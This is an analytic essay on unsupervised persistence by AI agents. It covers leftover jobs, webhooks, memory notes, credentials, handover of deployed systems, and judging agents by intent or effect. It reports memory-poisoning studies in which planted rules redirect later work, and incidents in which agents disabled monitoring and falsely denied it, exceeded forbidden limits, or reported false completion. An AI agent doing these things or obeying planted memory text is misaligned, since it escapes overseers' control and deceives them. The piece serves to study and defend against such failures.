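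## Stored data, dormant triggers and running processes

A company whose agents leave behind 30 unwanted artifacts every working day can't give them all the same attention, and most people would say it doesn't need to. Few administrators worry as much about an old log file as about a process that is reading the sales database. A ban on persistence also has to define which leftovers count. If every leftover file counted, an agent would break the ban by saving the report that the analyst asked for.

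The obvious approach is to sort artifacts into three grades, according to what has to happen before they have an effect.

| Grade | What must happen first | Sales case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inert data | Someone or something has to read it and act on it | The log file and, it seems, the memory note |
| Dormant trigger | A set time or event has to arrive | The nightly job and the webhook |
| Running process | Nothing | The watching process |

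On this graded view, inert data is harmless, a dormant trigger will start an action if its condition is met, and a running process is already acting. The three are like a recipe, an oven on a timer and an oven that is already hot when someone leaves the house. The grades are easy to apply because an administrator can usually classify an artifact by type without working out its purpose.

The service account doesn't fit any of the grades. Its key is a line of text that does nothing by itself, so it would count as inert data, but it also gives the nightly job access to the database. The boundaries between the grades have problems too.

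### Text that works as an instruction

For ordinary software, a stored note is only data. A language model takes its instructions as text, so for an agent the same note can be both data and an instruction. Whether it acts as an instruction depends largely on how it gets into the model's input.

*Memorix* (2026) describes how files usually enter the model's input in coding agents. Rule files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, enter automatically and in full before the agent starts work. An ordinary file enters only if the agent opens it. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect when the agent uses files in that folder.

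Agents can write some of these files themselves. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, in all three, notes written to memory files reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user-level file reappeared in every project. Deleting the file did not fully remove the note, because the transcript of the earlier session still contained a copy.

The copy matters if someone resumes that session, because all three agents then load the transcript without checking where its entries came from. When the researchers added a forged entry in the right format, each agent loaded it as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. A company that wants to keep transcripts as evidence should therefore store them where no agent can resume them.

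Not every agent has such a memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write its own lasting instructions, while five others, including SWE-agent, treated each task as independent. A sentence saved during one task could therefore act as an instruction in later Gemini CLI tasks but have no effect on later SWE-agent tasks.

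Li and colleagues tested the memory files with a script in place of the model, so the result shows what the software loads but not whether a model obeys it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey saved rules. In one example, an agent finds a planted note telling it to name Harbor Clearing, instead of Northstar Travel, as the recipient in future expense summaries. Once the agent had saved such a rule, the researchers removed the original note, started a new session and gave the agent an ordinary task. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules planted in outside content changed the agent's decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In about 56% of cases, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no sign of anything unusual, so a user who glanced at the work might well have accepted it.

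These rates include only cases in which the agent had saved the rule. Saving was more likely because the first task had asked the agent to adopt a new convention. The later task also always involved the decision the rule covered. A vague note like "check the sales report" may have no effect in a session about something else. Ding and colleagues describe another test, TriggerBench, in which agents became much worse at acting on a stored constraint without a reminder as their input grew longer.

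The planted rules changed work that someone had requested but didn't start any new work. Security specialists still treat this as a lasting form of attack. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who add instructions to an agent's memory to "persistently change the behavior" of the agent.

A line in OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist, by contrast, works as a scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software skips a run if the checklist contains only blank lines and headings, so an agent that adds the first item also switches the runs back on. If someone deletes the file, the runs go ahead and the model decides what to do. To stop the runs, an owner has to leave an empty checklist in place or disable the heartbeat.

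The effect of the note in the sales case therefore depends on where the agent wrote it.

| Where the agent writes "check the sales report" | What must happen before the note can have an effect |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary file | An agent opens the file |
| The transcript of Friday's session | Someone resumes that session |
| The reporting project's memory file | A session starts in that project |
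| The user-level memory file | A session starts in any project |
| The heartbeat checklist | At most 30 minutes pass, by default |

A sensible definition counts stored text, such as a note, as persistence only if software loads it without anyone choosing it. Otherwise every document might count, since an agent might open any of them. This definition excludes a spreadsheet with a malicious instruction in one of its cells, which could still mislead an agent that opened it. The remedy for that is to limit what an agent will do based on instructions it finds in a document, since a ban on leaving documents behind would make most office work impossible.

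### Long-running agents that rarely run

The boundary between dormant triggers and running processes is also unclear. The long-lived agents on Cloudflare's platform run only intermittently and use no computing power in between. According to Cloudflare's documentation, an agent can be woken by a web request, an email, a stored alarm, a user's connection or a call from another program. An agent that spends three minutes every morning checking a project's deadlines is dormant 99.8% of the time.

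Amazon Web Services' *Lambda durable functions* describes a cloud service whose programs can execute for up to a year and pause for hours or days without computing charges. To resume a program, the system runs its code again from the beginning and skips completed steps. The program may therefore be "executing" for months while hardly any computing takes place.

On both platforms, whether an agent is running or dormant mainly affects its cost. A dormant agent that wakes when an email arrives can have the same permissions as one that has been running all day, and can use them in the same ways. This is why Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent by its lasting state. Under their definition, an agent that wakes once a day is always-on if it acts on what it stored earlier, while one that runs continuously but forgets everything between requests is not. *Synergy* (2026), which presents a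 design for a general-purpose agent, similarly states that a scheduled task "is not a different species of computation" from interactive work.

The watching process in the sales case has the opposite mismatch. It is always running but spends nearly all its time waiting for a late entry. The agent could instead have had the database send a webhook whenever an entry arrived. Under the graded view, the process would be more serious than the webhook, although both would respond to the same event in the same way.

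The grades also don't reliably predict how long something will last, since a restart ends many running processes but leaves scheduled jobs in place. The agent in Cloudflare's main example sets up its nine o'clock check every time it wakes. If someone deleted that schedule but not the code that sets it, the agent would recreate it the next time an event woke it.

The distinction matters to an administrator who has to stop an artifact, because a dormant agent has no running process to list or kill. The administrator has to remove whatever can wake it, or the permissions it will have when it wakes.

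### Whether leftover code will ever act

If an administrator could tell that a script would never do anything harmful, its grade wouldn't matter. Often this is possible. The nightly job might be twenty lines long, and a competent person could read it in a few minutes. But no method can give the right answer for every script, as a short argument shows:

1. Suppose that someone has a checker that can read any script and always say correctly whether it will ever delete the sales database.
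2. Take any program, and write a script that simulates the program and deletes the database if the simulation finishes.
3. This script deletes the database only if the program finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1951 that covers every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. Rice's theorem concerns the results programs return, but a program can do harm without returning one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore proves a version for the actions programs perform.

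It is harder to confirm that code is safe than that it is dangerous. If a script will eventually delete the database, someone who runs it for long enough on a copy, under the same conditions, will see the deletion, but no amount of watching can prove that a script will never delete it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) establishes this asymmetry for a program's visible behaviour, including what it publishes. Any set of rules strict enough to reject every dangerous script will also reject some harmless ones.

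Agents have the same problem as scripts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no general method can predict whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program, because the agent inherits the problem from the programs it uses. The paper also proves that the question becomes decidable for inputs below any fixed length, because a finite table could list the right answers. This has little practical use, since the proof doesn't provide a way to fill in the table.

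These theorems rule out only a perfect method, but hidden triggers like the one in Davis Lu's program have also been hard to detect in practice. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) rebuilt a leading detector and ran it on more than 500,000 apps. The detector could analyse about 80% of them, but it raised too many false alarms to be useful. Reducing the false alarms made it miss many sensitive operations. For an artifact like the webhook, even a perfect reading of the code would not reveal when the report will next fail.

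A cautious rule treats any artifact an agent leaves behind as able to act unless something outside the artifact prevents it. Limited permissions can do this. For example, a script with read-only access to a database can't delete it, whatever its code contains.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that running a program for a fixed number of steps shows whether it performs an action within those steps. This test proves little by itself, because a program can act later, as with Makwana's script at Fannie Mae, which would have looked harmless for three months. The test becomes useful if the system also stops the program after those steps, so it can't act later.

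This caution means that many harmless scripts will count as persistence. That would be unreasonable if they then had to be deleted, but it is a modest burden if each one needs a named owner and an end date.

### Six kinds of persistence

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose dropping the single scale. They argue that persistence covers several separate things, and that people should report it "object by object" instead of inferring it from a label such as "long-term agent". They distinguish six kinds of persistence, and the sales case illustrates them fairly well.

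| Kind | What persists | Sales case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | The conversation, from one turn to the next | Friday's session, if someone can resume it |
| Task | Work that can pause, resume or continue unattended | The watching process |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | The memory note |
| Skill | Procedures that the agent can run again | The script that rebuilds the report |
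| Environmental | Changes to the world outside the agent | The corrected report, the nightly job and the webhook |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act | The service account and its key |

The main advantage of this list is that it covers the service account. Zhu and Cai consider lasting permission a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because policies may change and assumptions may expire while an agent can still modify live systems. They would require renewal conditions, a means of revocation, budget limits and audit records for such permission, not all of which an old conversation needs.

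The list also prevents a common mistake in describing products, which is to call an agent "persistent" without saying what persists. The word could describe an agent that remembers a user's preferences for years but has no permission to act between sessions, or one that has no memory but holds a permanent access key.

Zhu and Cai's six kinds don't separate artifacts that can start something from those that can't. The webhook and the corrected report both count as changes to the agent's surroundings, but they need different treatment because only the webhook can start something. Ding and colleagues make trigger conditions a separate type, which is better for this purpose. This is a minor criticism of Zhu and Cai, who were reviewing what agent systems can do and had no need to rank what an agent leaves on a server.

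### Starting, authority and reach

Three properties seem to matter most in deciding whether an artifact counts as persistence and how seriously to take it: whether it can start action without a person deciding to start it, its authority (what it has permission to do), and its reach (how many systems, sessions and people it can affect). For example, a note that loads in every project has greater reach than an identically worded note that loads in only one.

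| Artifact | What starts it | Authority | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly job | The clock | Reads the sales database and rebuilds the report | The report and its readers |
| Watching process | A late entry | Reads the sales database | The sales database |
| Service account and key | Nothing, until someone or something logs in | Reads the sales database | Anyone or anything that obtains the key |
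| Webhook | A failed report | Everything that the new agent session may do | Every system that the session can use |
| Memory note | A session that loads it | None of its own | One project or all of them |
| Log file | Nothing | None | Whoever reads it |

This changes which artifact is most concerning. The watching process is the only one in the highest of the three grades, but it can only read one database. The webhook is classed as a dormant trigger, but it can start an agent that chooses its own actions and may have much wider permissions. An administrator who has time to deal with only one of them on Monday should choose the webhook.

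Ding and colleagues also ask where a stored item came from, whether anyone can change it, and whether anyone can reverse the decisions it led to. These properties affect how hard an artifact is to supervise and how much damage a mistake will do. But an artifact that can't start anything, grants no authority and reaches nobody leaves very little to supervise. Ding and colleagues hold that the closer an item is to a commitment to act, the stronger the guarantees it needs.

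Artifacts should also be judged in combination. The key can't start anything, and the nightly job can't access the database without the key, but together they can read the sales figures every night for years. Similarly, a memory note in the project's memory file has no effect until someone opens a session there, which might never happen. But when the report fails, the webhook opens a session, the software loads the note, and the new agent has an instruction that nobody chose to give it that day.

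An inventory should therefore record which artifacts can start, load or grant authority to others. A reviewer who saw only the note would probably be right to leave it alone, but would have good reason to remove at least one of the two after also seeing the webhook.

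## When the finished work is itself a running system

If the task is to deliver a website, a monitoring service, a trading program or another agent, success means that something keeps running after the agent stops. An administrator would normally have good reason to stop an unfamiliar program that answers strangers' requests at all hours, but that program may be the website the principal ordered. A completion test that required the agent to remove everything able to act would make it destroy its own work.

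Agents can already fill such orders with little help. In June 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts that let an agent put software online before anyone has signed up. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that agents can use them to deploy websites and other agents. In a post of the same name, Willison (2026) describes having GPT-5.5 build a small web tool and successfully deploy it this way.

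The main answer to the problem is that handover changes whose system it is. Before handover, the website runs on the agent's permission to do the task. Afterwards, it runs because its owner chooses to run it. A house also stays up after the builders leave, and nobody thinks of it as the builders' continued presence. The completion test then applies to the agent and its access but not to the delivered system. (A standing assignment is different, because there the agent itself carries on working.)

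An agent does not hand over its work just by announcing that it has finished. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that in the protocols agents use to exchange work, a "completed" status does not establish that the principal got the desired result.

### How people hand over running systems

Builders and software engineers both have established procedures for handing over finished work. RICS's *Defining completion of construction works* (2011), a guide for British surveyors, lists what completion often triggers: the client takes control of the building and bears the risk of damage, and the contractor no longer has to insure or secure the works. Designing Buildings' *Handover of the construction site to the client* lists the keys and documents the client should receive.

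At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs) look after important services that other teams built. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review that a service must go through before SREs accept responsibility for it.

| Step | A building | A software service at Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance test | The client's representative inspects the work | SREs check the service against a list and agree on improvements with its developers |
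| Named owner | The client takes possession | A particular SRE team takes responsibility |
| Documentation | Owner's manual, log book, and health and safety file | Written documentation, training sessions and practical exercises |
| Credentials | Keys, fobs and transmitter controls | Access rights pass to the SREs in stages |
| Builder's access | The builders' keys stop working | The developers stay available to advise |

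It helps to agree on the acceptance test early, because "finished" can mean several things. RICS explains that under one standard British contract, a client can refuse a usable but unfinished building unless the defects are very minor. Under another, known defects can remain as long as they don't prevent the client from using the building. RICS advises the parties to settle this before they sign. A principal could similarly define "finished" in one sentence before the agent starts, such as "it's finished when a customer can book, pay and cancel".

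Some faults appear only when a system is in use. *Making the most of an SRE service takeover* (Hilton, 2017) describes a period in which each alert goes to a developer and a site reliability engineer (SRE) at the same time, while the developer remains responsible. Hilton also recommends agreeing in advance on how to judge, some months later, whether the handover succeeded.

Removing the builder's access is easy to forget. Some new houses have locks that accept a shared builders' key until the owner moves in. According to Allegion's *Keying*, using the owner's key resets the lock so that the builders' key no longer works. But somebody has to do this in every lock, and DoorwaysPlus, a door hardware seller, warns that people on smaller projects sometimes overlook the step entirely. A side door the owner never uses could still open to the builders' key years later. Some of an agent's access can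 be missed in the same way, since the agent may hold a separate credential for every service it used.

Google's procedure would be too slow for most of what agents build. Two or three engineers typically needed two or three quarters to complete it, whereas an agent can put a website online in an afternoon. Google reduced the individual review that new services needed by building its common requirements into a shared platform.

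Hosting companies have begun to do something similar when ownership changes. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* combines a named owner with automatic expiry. The agent gives the principal a link, and the principal has 60 minutes to sign in and complete the claim. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

The arrangement has drawbacks. If an agent finishes at 2 a.m., its work may be gone before the principal wakes up. Vercel's *Claim Deployments* describes a similar transfer with a code that lasts 24 hours. Anyone who obtains the link can claim the site. A claim is evidence that somebody wants the site, but the site may still not work.

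### A booking site for a repair shop

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an agent for a website where customers can book a repair and pay a deposit. The agent builds the site, puts it online and stops. The things it leaves behind have different purposes.

| Purpose | Examples | What should happen at handover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product | Booking pages, the bookings database, a job that emails customers the day before | The owner tests and accepts it |
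| What the product needs | Hosting account, domain name, payment and email keys, nightly backup | The owner takes over the accounts and gets new keys |
| What only the builder needed | Test customers, a debugging page that lists every booking, the agent's key for changing the code | The agent or the host removes it |

The owner can sort them by asking what the site would need if the agent never came back. Switching things off to see what breaks is less reliable, because a missed domain renewal might not cause a problem for a year.

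The services that the product depends on take the most work to transfer. Vercel can move an attached database along with a site, but only from three database providers, and the shop may have to arrange its payment and email accounts separately. The owner also needs new keys, entered somewhere that the agent can't read. Texas State University's *Contractor Building Key Form* has spaces for the dates on which a contractor receives and returns each key, which works for metal keys, but a digital key can remain in the agent's session log or the site's code after the agent has "returned" it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a security scan of seven early-stage products built with AI, which found passwords and other secrets written directly into code.

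Components that only the builder needed, such as a debugging page, are the clearest case for removal. The owner loses nothing when the page is removed, so there is no reason to keep it, even though it might pass the awareness and revocability tests if the owner knows about it and can delete it. The tests can give different results for the reminder job, which is useful and may run for years.

The payment card industry's security standard requires organisations to remove test data and test accounts before a system goes into production, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.6*. An earlier version of the rule, quoted in KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 6.3.1*, also covered development accounts and passwords.

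The agent's key for changing the code is the most dangerous of these leftovers. If the code is on GitHub, the agent may have used a deploy key, which gives access to a single project. According to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024), such keys don't belong to any user and have no timed expiry. If the hosting company publishes every change automatically, anyone who holds a key with write access can change the live site.

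The owner might try to remove the agent by uninstalling its GitHub app. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* states that this does not delete deploy keys the app created through its installation, but that deleting a personal access token does delete the deploy keys created with it. An owner can't be expected to know the difference, so the handover should include a check that the agent's deploy key no longer works.

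The order of the handover steps also matters. If the agent loses its access before the transfer is done, nobody may be able to complete it. If the owner makes the final test booking before the agent deletes the debugging page, the deletion could break something without anyone noticing, so the test should come after the agent's last change.

### Products that contain a language model

The booking site might include a chat assistant that calls a language model, perhaps the same model that built the site. Using the same model would not mean the builder is still running. Zhu and Cai treat an agent system as a combination of a model, the software around it, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The assistant may share only the model with the builder. It has different instructions, and it can create bookings but can't change the code.

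The verdict changes if the assistant loads the builder's memory or uses the builder's credentials, because the assistant then keeps some of the builder's permission after the task ends. The assistant should have its own memory and a key that belongs to the shop. Cancelling that key should stop the assistant without breaking the ordinary booking form.

If the shop ordered an agent that answers customers' emails, acceptance is harder because a few good replies prove little. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent succeeds with probability p each time and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. An agent that handles 95% of emails properly would handle 20 in a row without a mistake only about 36% of the time. The shop would do better with a trial period, like the one Hilton describes, in which the agent drafts replies and the owner sends them.

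### Products that call back their builder

Suppose the booking site restarts the agent that built it whenever a customer gets an error, and gives the agent access to the code. Recalling a builder has respectable precedents. Designing Buildings' *Practical completion* describes a defects liability period after a building is complete, and Google normally keeps a service's developers on call after the SREs take over.

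At Google, however, an engineer on the receiving team decides when to call the developers. Here the site calls the agent automatically, and its error report might include whatever the customer typed into the booking form. A stranger could use the form to send instructions to an agent that can change the site. It would be safer to send the report to the owner, who could start a new session with temporary access. The site might stay broken overnight, which a bicycle shop can probably tolerate. A business that can't could order automatic repairs as a separate service, with its own limits and end date.

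Even if a system's builder returns only when a person calls, the owner may still depend on that builder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019) reports that a contractor, David Tinley, hid code in programs he designed for Siemens so that they malfunctioned after a certain date. Siemens didn't know the cause and had to have him fix them. It chose to call him each time, but it was relying on the person who had caused the fault. An owner also needs to be able to call someone else, which requires having the code, the documentation and control of the accounts.

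### Owners who can't operate what they ordered

The shop's owner may not be able to read any of the code. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, note that people with little programming knowledge may struggle to find vulnerabilities in applications they have created with AI. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed applications it examined, and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity. A working booking form is therefore not enough reason to accept the site as finished, although these results don't show that sites built by people are safer.

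Still, requiring every owner to understand the code would be unreasonable. People buy houses without being able to rewire them. The Queensland Building and Construction Commission's *Handover* requires a new house to be "suitable for occupation", meaning it has power and water, is weatherproof and functions as a normal home. The buyer can check most of that and hire an inspector for the rest. Similarly, the shop's owner could test the system by making and cancelling a booking, and have an independent person or program check its security.

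*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers takeoverability, which is a better standard than understanding. It measures whether a new responsible person can identify the current version, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore the service. The owner could test this at handover by switching the site off and on again without the agent's help. If the owner can't do this, the shop needs a named person or company that can.

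According to the paper, if the responsible person is temporarily unavailable, the site should be able to continue safely, reduce what it does or wait. For example, if payments started failing while the owner was on holiday, the site could stop taking deposits and show the shop's phone number.

The shop could also hire the agent to run the site. That may be sensible, but the agent would then remain active after building it, and its continued access would need separate permission.

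### Components that nobody ordered

Suppose the agent also adds a program that checks competitors' prices every hour. The agent's developer might call it part of the product because it runs on the shop's server and was there when the owner accepted the site. If those reasons were enough, an agent could exempt anything from the completion test by putting it inside something the principal wanted.

An unrequested component should stay if the product needs it, and the handover documents should list it. The owner of a booking site probably didn't ask for backups, for example, but the site needs them to be reliable. A component the product doesn't need, such as one that collects competitors' prices, should be off unless the owner decides to switch it on. Visitor statistics are a borderline case, and asking the owner is easier than deciding whether a modern website "needs" them.

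### Handover on paper

Critics can object that handover may change the name on an account without changing who has control. A company could label every long-running agent a "deliverable", get the customer to click "accept", and keep the ability to change the agent at any time.

Records can easily make an approval control look as if it works when it doesn't. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through people's accounts. The credentials that let an agent session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval. The paper warns that unless a team sets up separate identities, the records look the same as those of a working two-person control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue that could report an approval while an action bypassed the person. It concludes that a gate that can't change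 what happens only "records assent".

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, or a lack of necessary safety updates, within its control. The directive also counts the ability to supply software updates as a form of control, so a company that can still update the booking site has not given up control in this sense. The directive concerns compensation rather than supervision, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

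The objection holds for handovers that consist only of a signature. To address it, the handover should test control directly. Someone tries the agent's old credentials to confirm that they fail, and the owner changes the opening hours and shuts the site down without the builder's help. Refusing the handover must also have a consequence, as it does with Cloudflare's temporary accounts, where an unclaimed site disappears.

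Sometimes the owner will want the builder to keep some control, because a site that nobody updates becomes less secure. The builder can then work under a maintenance agreement that states what it may change and when its access ends. The owner would know that the handover was only partial, and could give the work to someone else when the agreement expired.

These checks find access that the builder has kept, but they wouldn't have exposed Tinley's code before its date arrived, because he needed no access as long as Siemens called him when the programs failed. An independent review before acceptance might have found the code. Failing that, Siemens's best chance was to have someone else investigate the first malfunction.

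## Whether intent or effect should decide

David Tinley designed the programs he wrote for Siemens to fail after a certain date. A careless programmer could have caused the same breakdowns by accident. People who want to ban unsupervised persistence disagree about whether to judge an agent only by what it left behind or also by why it did so.

### Judging by effect

If effect decides, a service account that the agent forgot to delete breaks the rule just as much as one it planted. Both let anyone with the key read the sales database, and the administrator finds both in the same list of accounts. The administrator can remove them without working out what the agent was trying to do, and calling an account a mistake doesn't excuse it.

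Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, give a formal definition of this kind. They count a run as a loss of control if, at some time t,

a_t ∉ A_auth(s_t) and Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅,

and no prevention mechanism interrupts the change. In words:

- s_t is the state of the environment at time t, such as the accounts, jobs and files on the company's systems;
- a_t is the action that the agent takes;
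- A_auth(s_t) is the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state, and ∉ means that the agent's action is not among them;
- Δ(s_t, a_t) is the change that the action makes to anything an outside observer could check, and ≠ ∅ means that there is some change.

If the analyst's company had forbidden new webhooks, the one in the sales case would count as a loss of control as soon as it existed, even if no report ever failed. If the reporting system had refused to register it, nothing would have changed, so there would be no loss of control.

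The definition has two gaps when applied to persistence. It assumes the set of authorised actions is already specified, but the analyst never told the agent whether it could create a webhook. It also applies to each action only when the agent takes it, so it doesn't cover a job that the company authorised and then stopped needing. To cover that job, a rule would have to treat each nightly run as a new action that needs current permission.

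### Agents that lost sight of a limit

Ying and colleagues used the definition to study why agents exceed their permission during legitimate work. They simulated 16 workplace tasks, each with explicit limits. In one, the agent had to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release, but not carry it out. They varied three things:

- **Goal pressure:** whether the task was urgent.
- **Constraint degradation:** whether the agent's software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that kept the goal but dropped the prohibitions. Long-running agents need summaries because a model can take in only so much text.
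- **Unsafe opportunity:** whether the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action.

The first experiment covered six tasks and five models, with 1,200 runs. These are the results with and without pressure combined, for 300 runs in each row:

| Prohibitions in the agent's input | Forbidden action possible | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | No | 0% |
| Kept | Yes | 9.3% |
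| Dropped | No | 0% |
| Dropped | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the definition, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The useful comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Pressure mattered less, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the prohibitions were missing and the action was possible.

In ten new tasks with all three factors present, agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated these runs with the prohibitions kept, the rate was 0%. They then used four tasks that had produced high rates to test whether summarising itself was the problem. Agents lost control in none of 100 runs when the summaries kept the prohibitions, and in 87% of runs when the summaries dropped them.

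The researchers dropped the prohibitions deliberately, so these figures don't show how often real summaries omit them. But the figures strongly support judging by effect. The agents were still pursuing the assigned goal, and an investigator looking for deceit would have found little, since an agent's status report disagreed with the system's true state in only 4.4% of runs in the ten-task experiment. The remedy was to repair the summary, which also doesn't require explaining the agent's motives.

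The effects were easy to judge consistently. A separate language model that hadn't seen the official verdicts agreed with all 250 in the ten-task experiment and with 94.5% in the first. One of the six failure types was "false completion", in which the agent reports that it has finished while something it should have contained is still active.

### What a motive would tell the company

Defenders of the intent view can accept all this and still object that the two service accounts call for different responses. A routine sweep will probably remove a forgotten account, but an agent that intended to keep running after its task has a reason to replace whatever the administrator removes.

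The same response would not suit both accidental and deliberate persistence. If a company suspended the agent and investigated every time it found a leftover, it would spend most of its effort on accidental ones. Only deleting each leftover would treat a deliberately hidden account the same as a forgotten test process.

Failed attempts are another difficulty for the effect view. Suppose an agent tries to create a hidden administrator account and the system blocks it. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, this is not a loss of control, but most administrators would worry more about that attempt than about a forgotten job. A rule could require the company to log and report blocked attempts regardless of motive, but whoever reads the report would still want to know why the agent tried.

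### Whether the agent would have acted anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. "Intent" in this sense need not imply that the agent has a mind like ours.

If the agent would not have started the process that watches the sales database had its own access to the database been assured, then it started the process to keep that access.

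This simple version fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. Either death would be reason enough for him, so he would still plant the bomb if it affected only one of them. Under the simple test, he therefore intended neither death. They instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would leave the agent with no reason to act.

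Suppose the agent gives a score of 3 to catching late entries, 3 to keeping its access, and −1 to the effort of starting the process.

| What would happen anyway | Score if it starts the process | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither outcome | 5 | 0 |
| Late entries get caught | 5 | 3 |
| The agent keeps its access | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 6 |

The agent would have no reason to start the process only if the late entries and continued access were both guaranteed anyway, so it intended both. If it had placed no value on access, starting the process would have scored 2, and doing nothing would have scored 3 with only the late entries guaranteed, so continued access would have been a side effect.

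*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined this definition, partly because the earlier one could imply that an agent intended something it had no power to influence. The refined definition also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. In the paper's example, a robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't otherwise fetch the coffee intends to stay on, even if it doesn't value staying on for its own sake. By the same reasoning, the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that left its accounts for other agents probably intended to leave them, although it was trying to complete its task.

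However, a ban on only intended persistence would catch the wrong agent. The diligent agent meant the nightly job to keep running because the report depends on it, so the ban would apply to that agent but not to one that left a job running because it forgot. A better question is whether the agent intended to keep more access than its task required. Answering that requires deciding what the task required, which was also the difficulty with the completion test.

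The definition also excludes side effects that the agent knew about. Ward and colleagues give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, although lawyers might call this indirect intent. The OpenClaw agent that explained why its scripts would be hard to stop and then left them running may belong in this category.

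### Running the test on a real model

Nobody can read an agent's scores from its software, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version based on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the outcome the agent may be aiming for and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They asked GPT-4 whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical help.

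A company could do something similar with the watching process by running the sales task many times on copies of its system, half of which already had a program for catching late entries. If the agent started its own process equally often on both kinds of copy, catching late entries probably wasn't its only reason. But the agent might also have overlooked the existing program.

Another of Ward and colleagues' examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that its access will continue could likewise change how it understands the whole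 task.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's own reasons if the agent chooses the best action in every variation and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

### Why evidence of motive is weak

Asking an agent about its intent is easier than running tests, but its answer may be false. Its written reasoning is more useful, though it can leave out something that influenced the agent's decision. Tests don't rely on the agent's account, but an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work.

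Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of traits such as self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated the evidence for both as "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. For deception, they couldn't rule out that models were matching patterns in artificial prompts instead of pursuing a goal. They recommend that regulators prioritise tests of behaviour over self-reports. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the experiment. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a better guide to how hard it is to prove motive than to current agents' goals.

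Developers have far more evidence than their customers, but they can't always settle the question either. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. While moving a program, the other removed a monitoring connection to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

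OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. "Persistence" here means perseverance, as it does in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. But an agent that wanted to outlast its task might also switch off a monitor. The false denial looks worse, though it could also have been a mistake.

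OpenAI could still judge how serious the incidents were. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider them its most severe.

### Instructions planted by someone else

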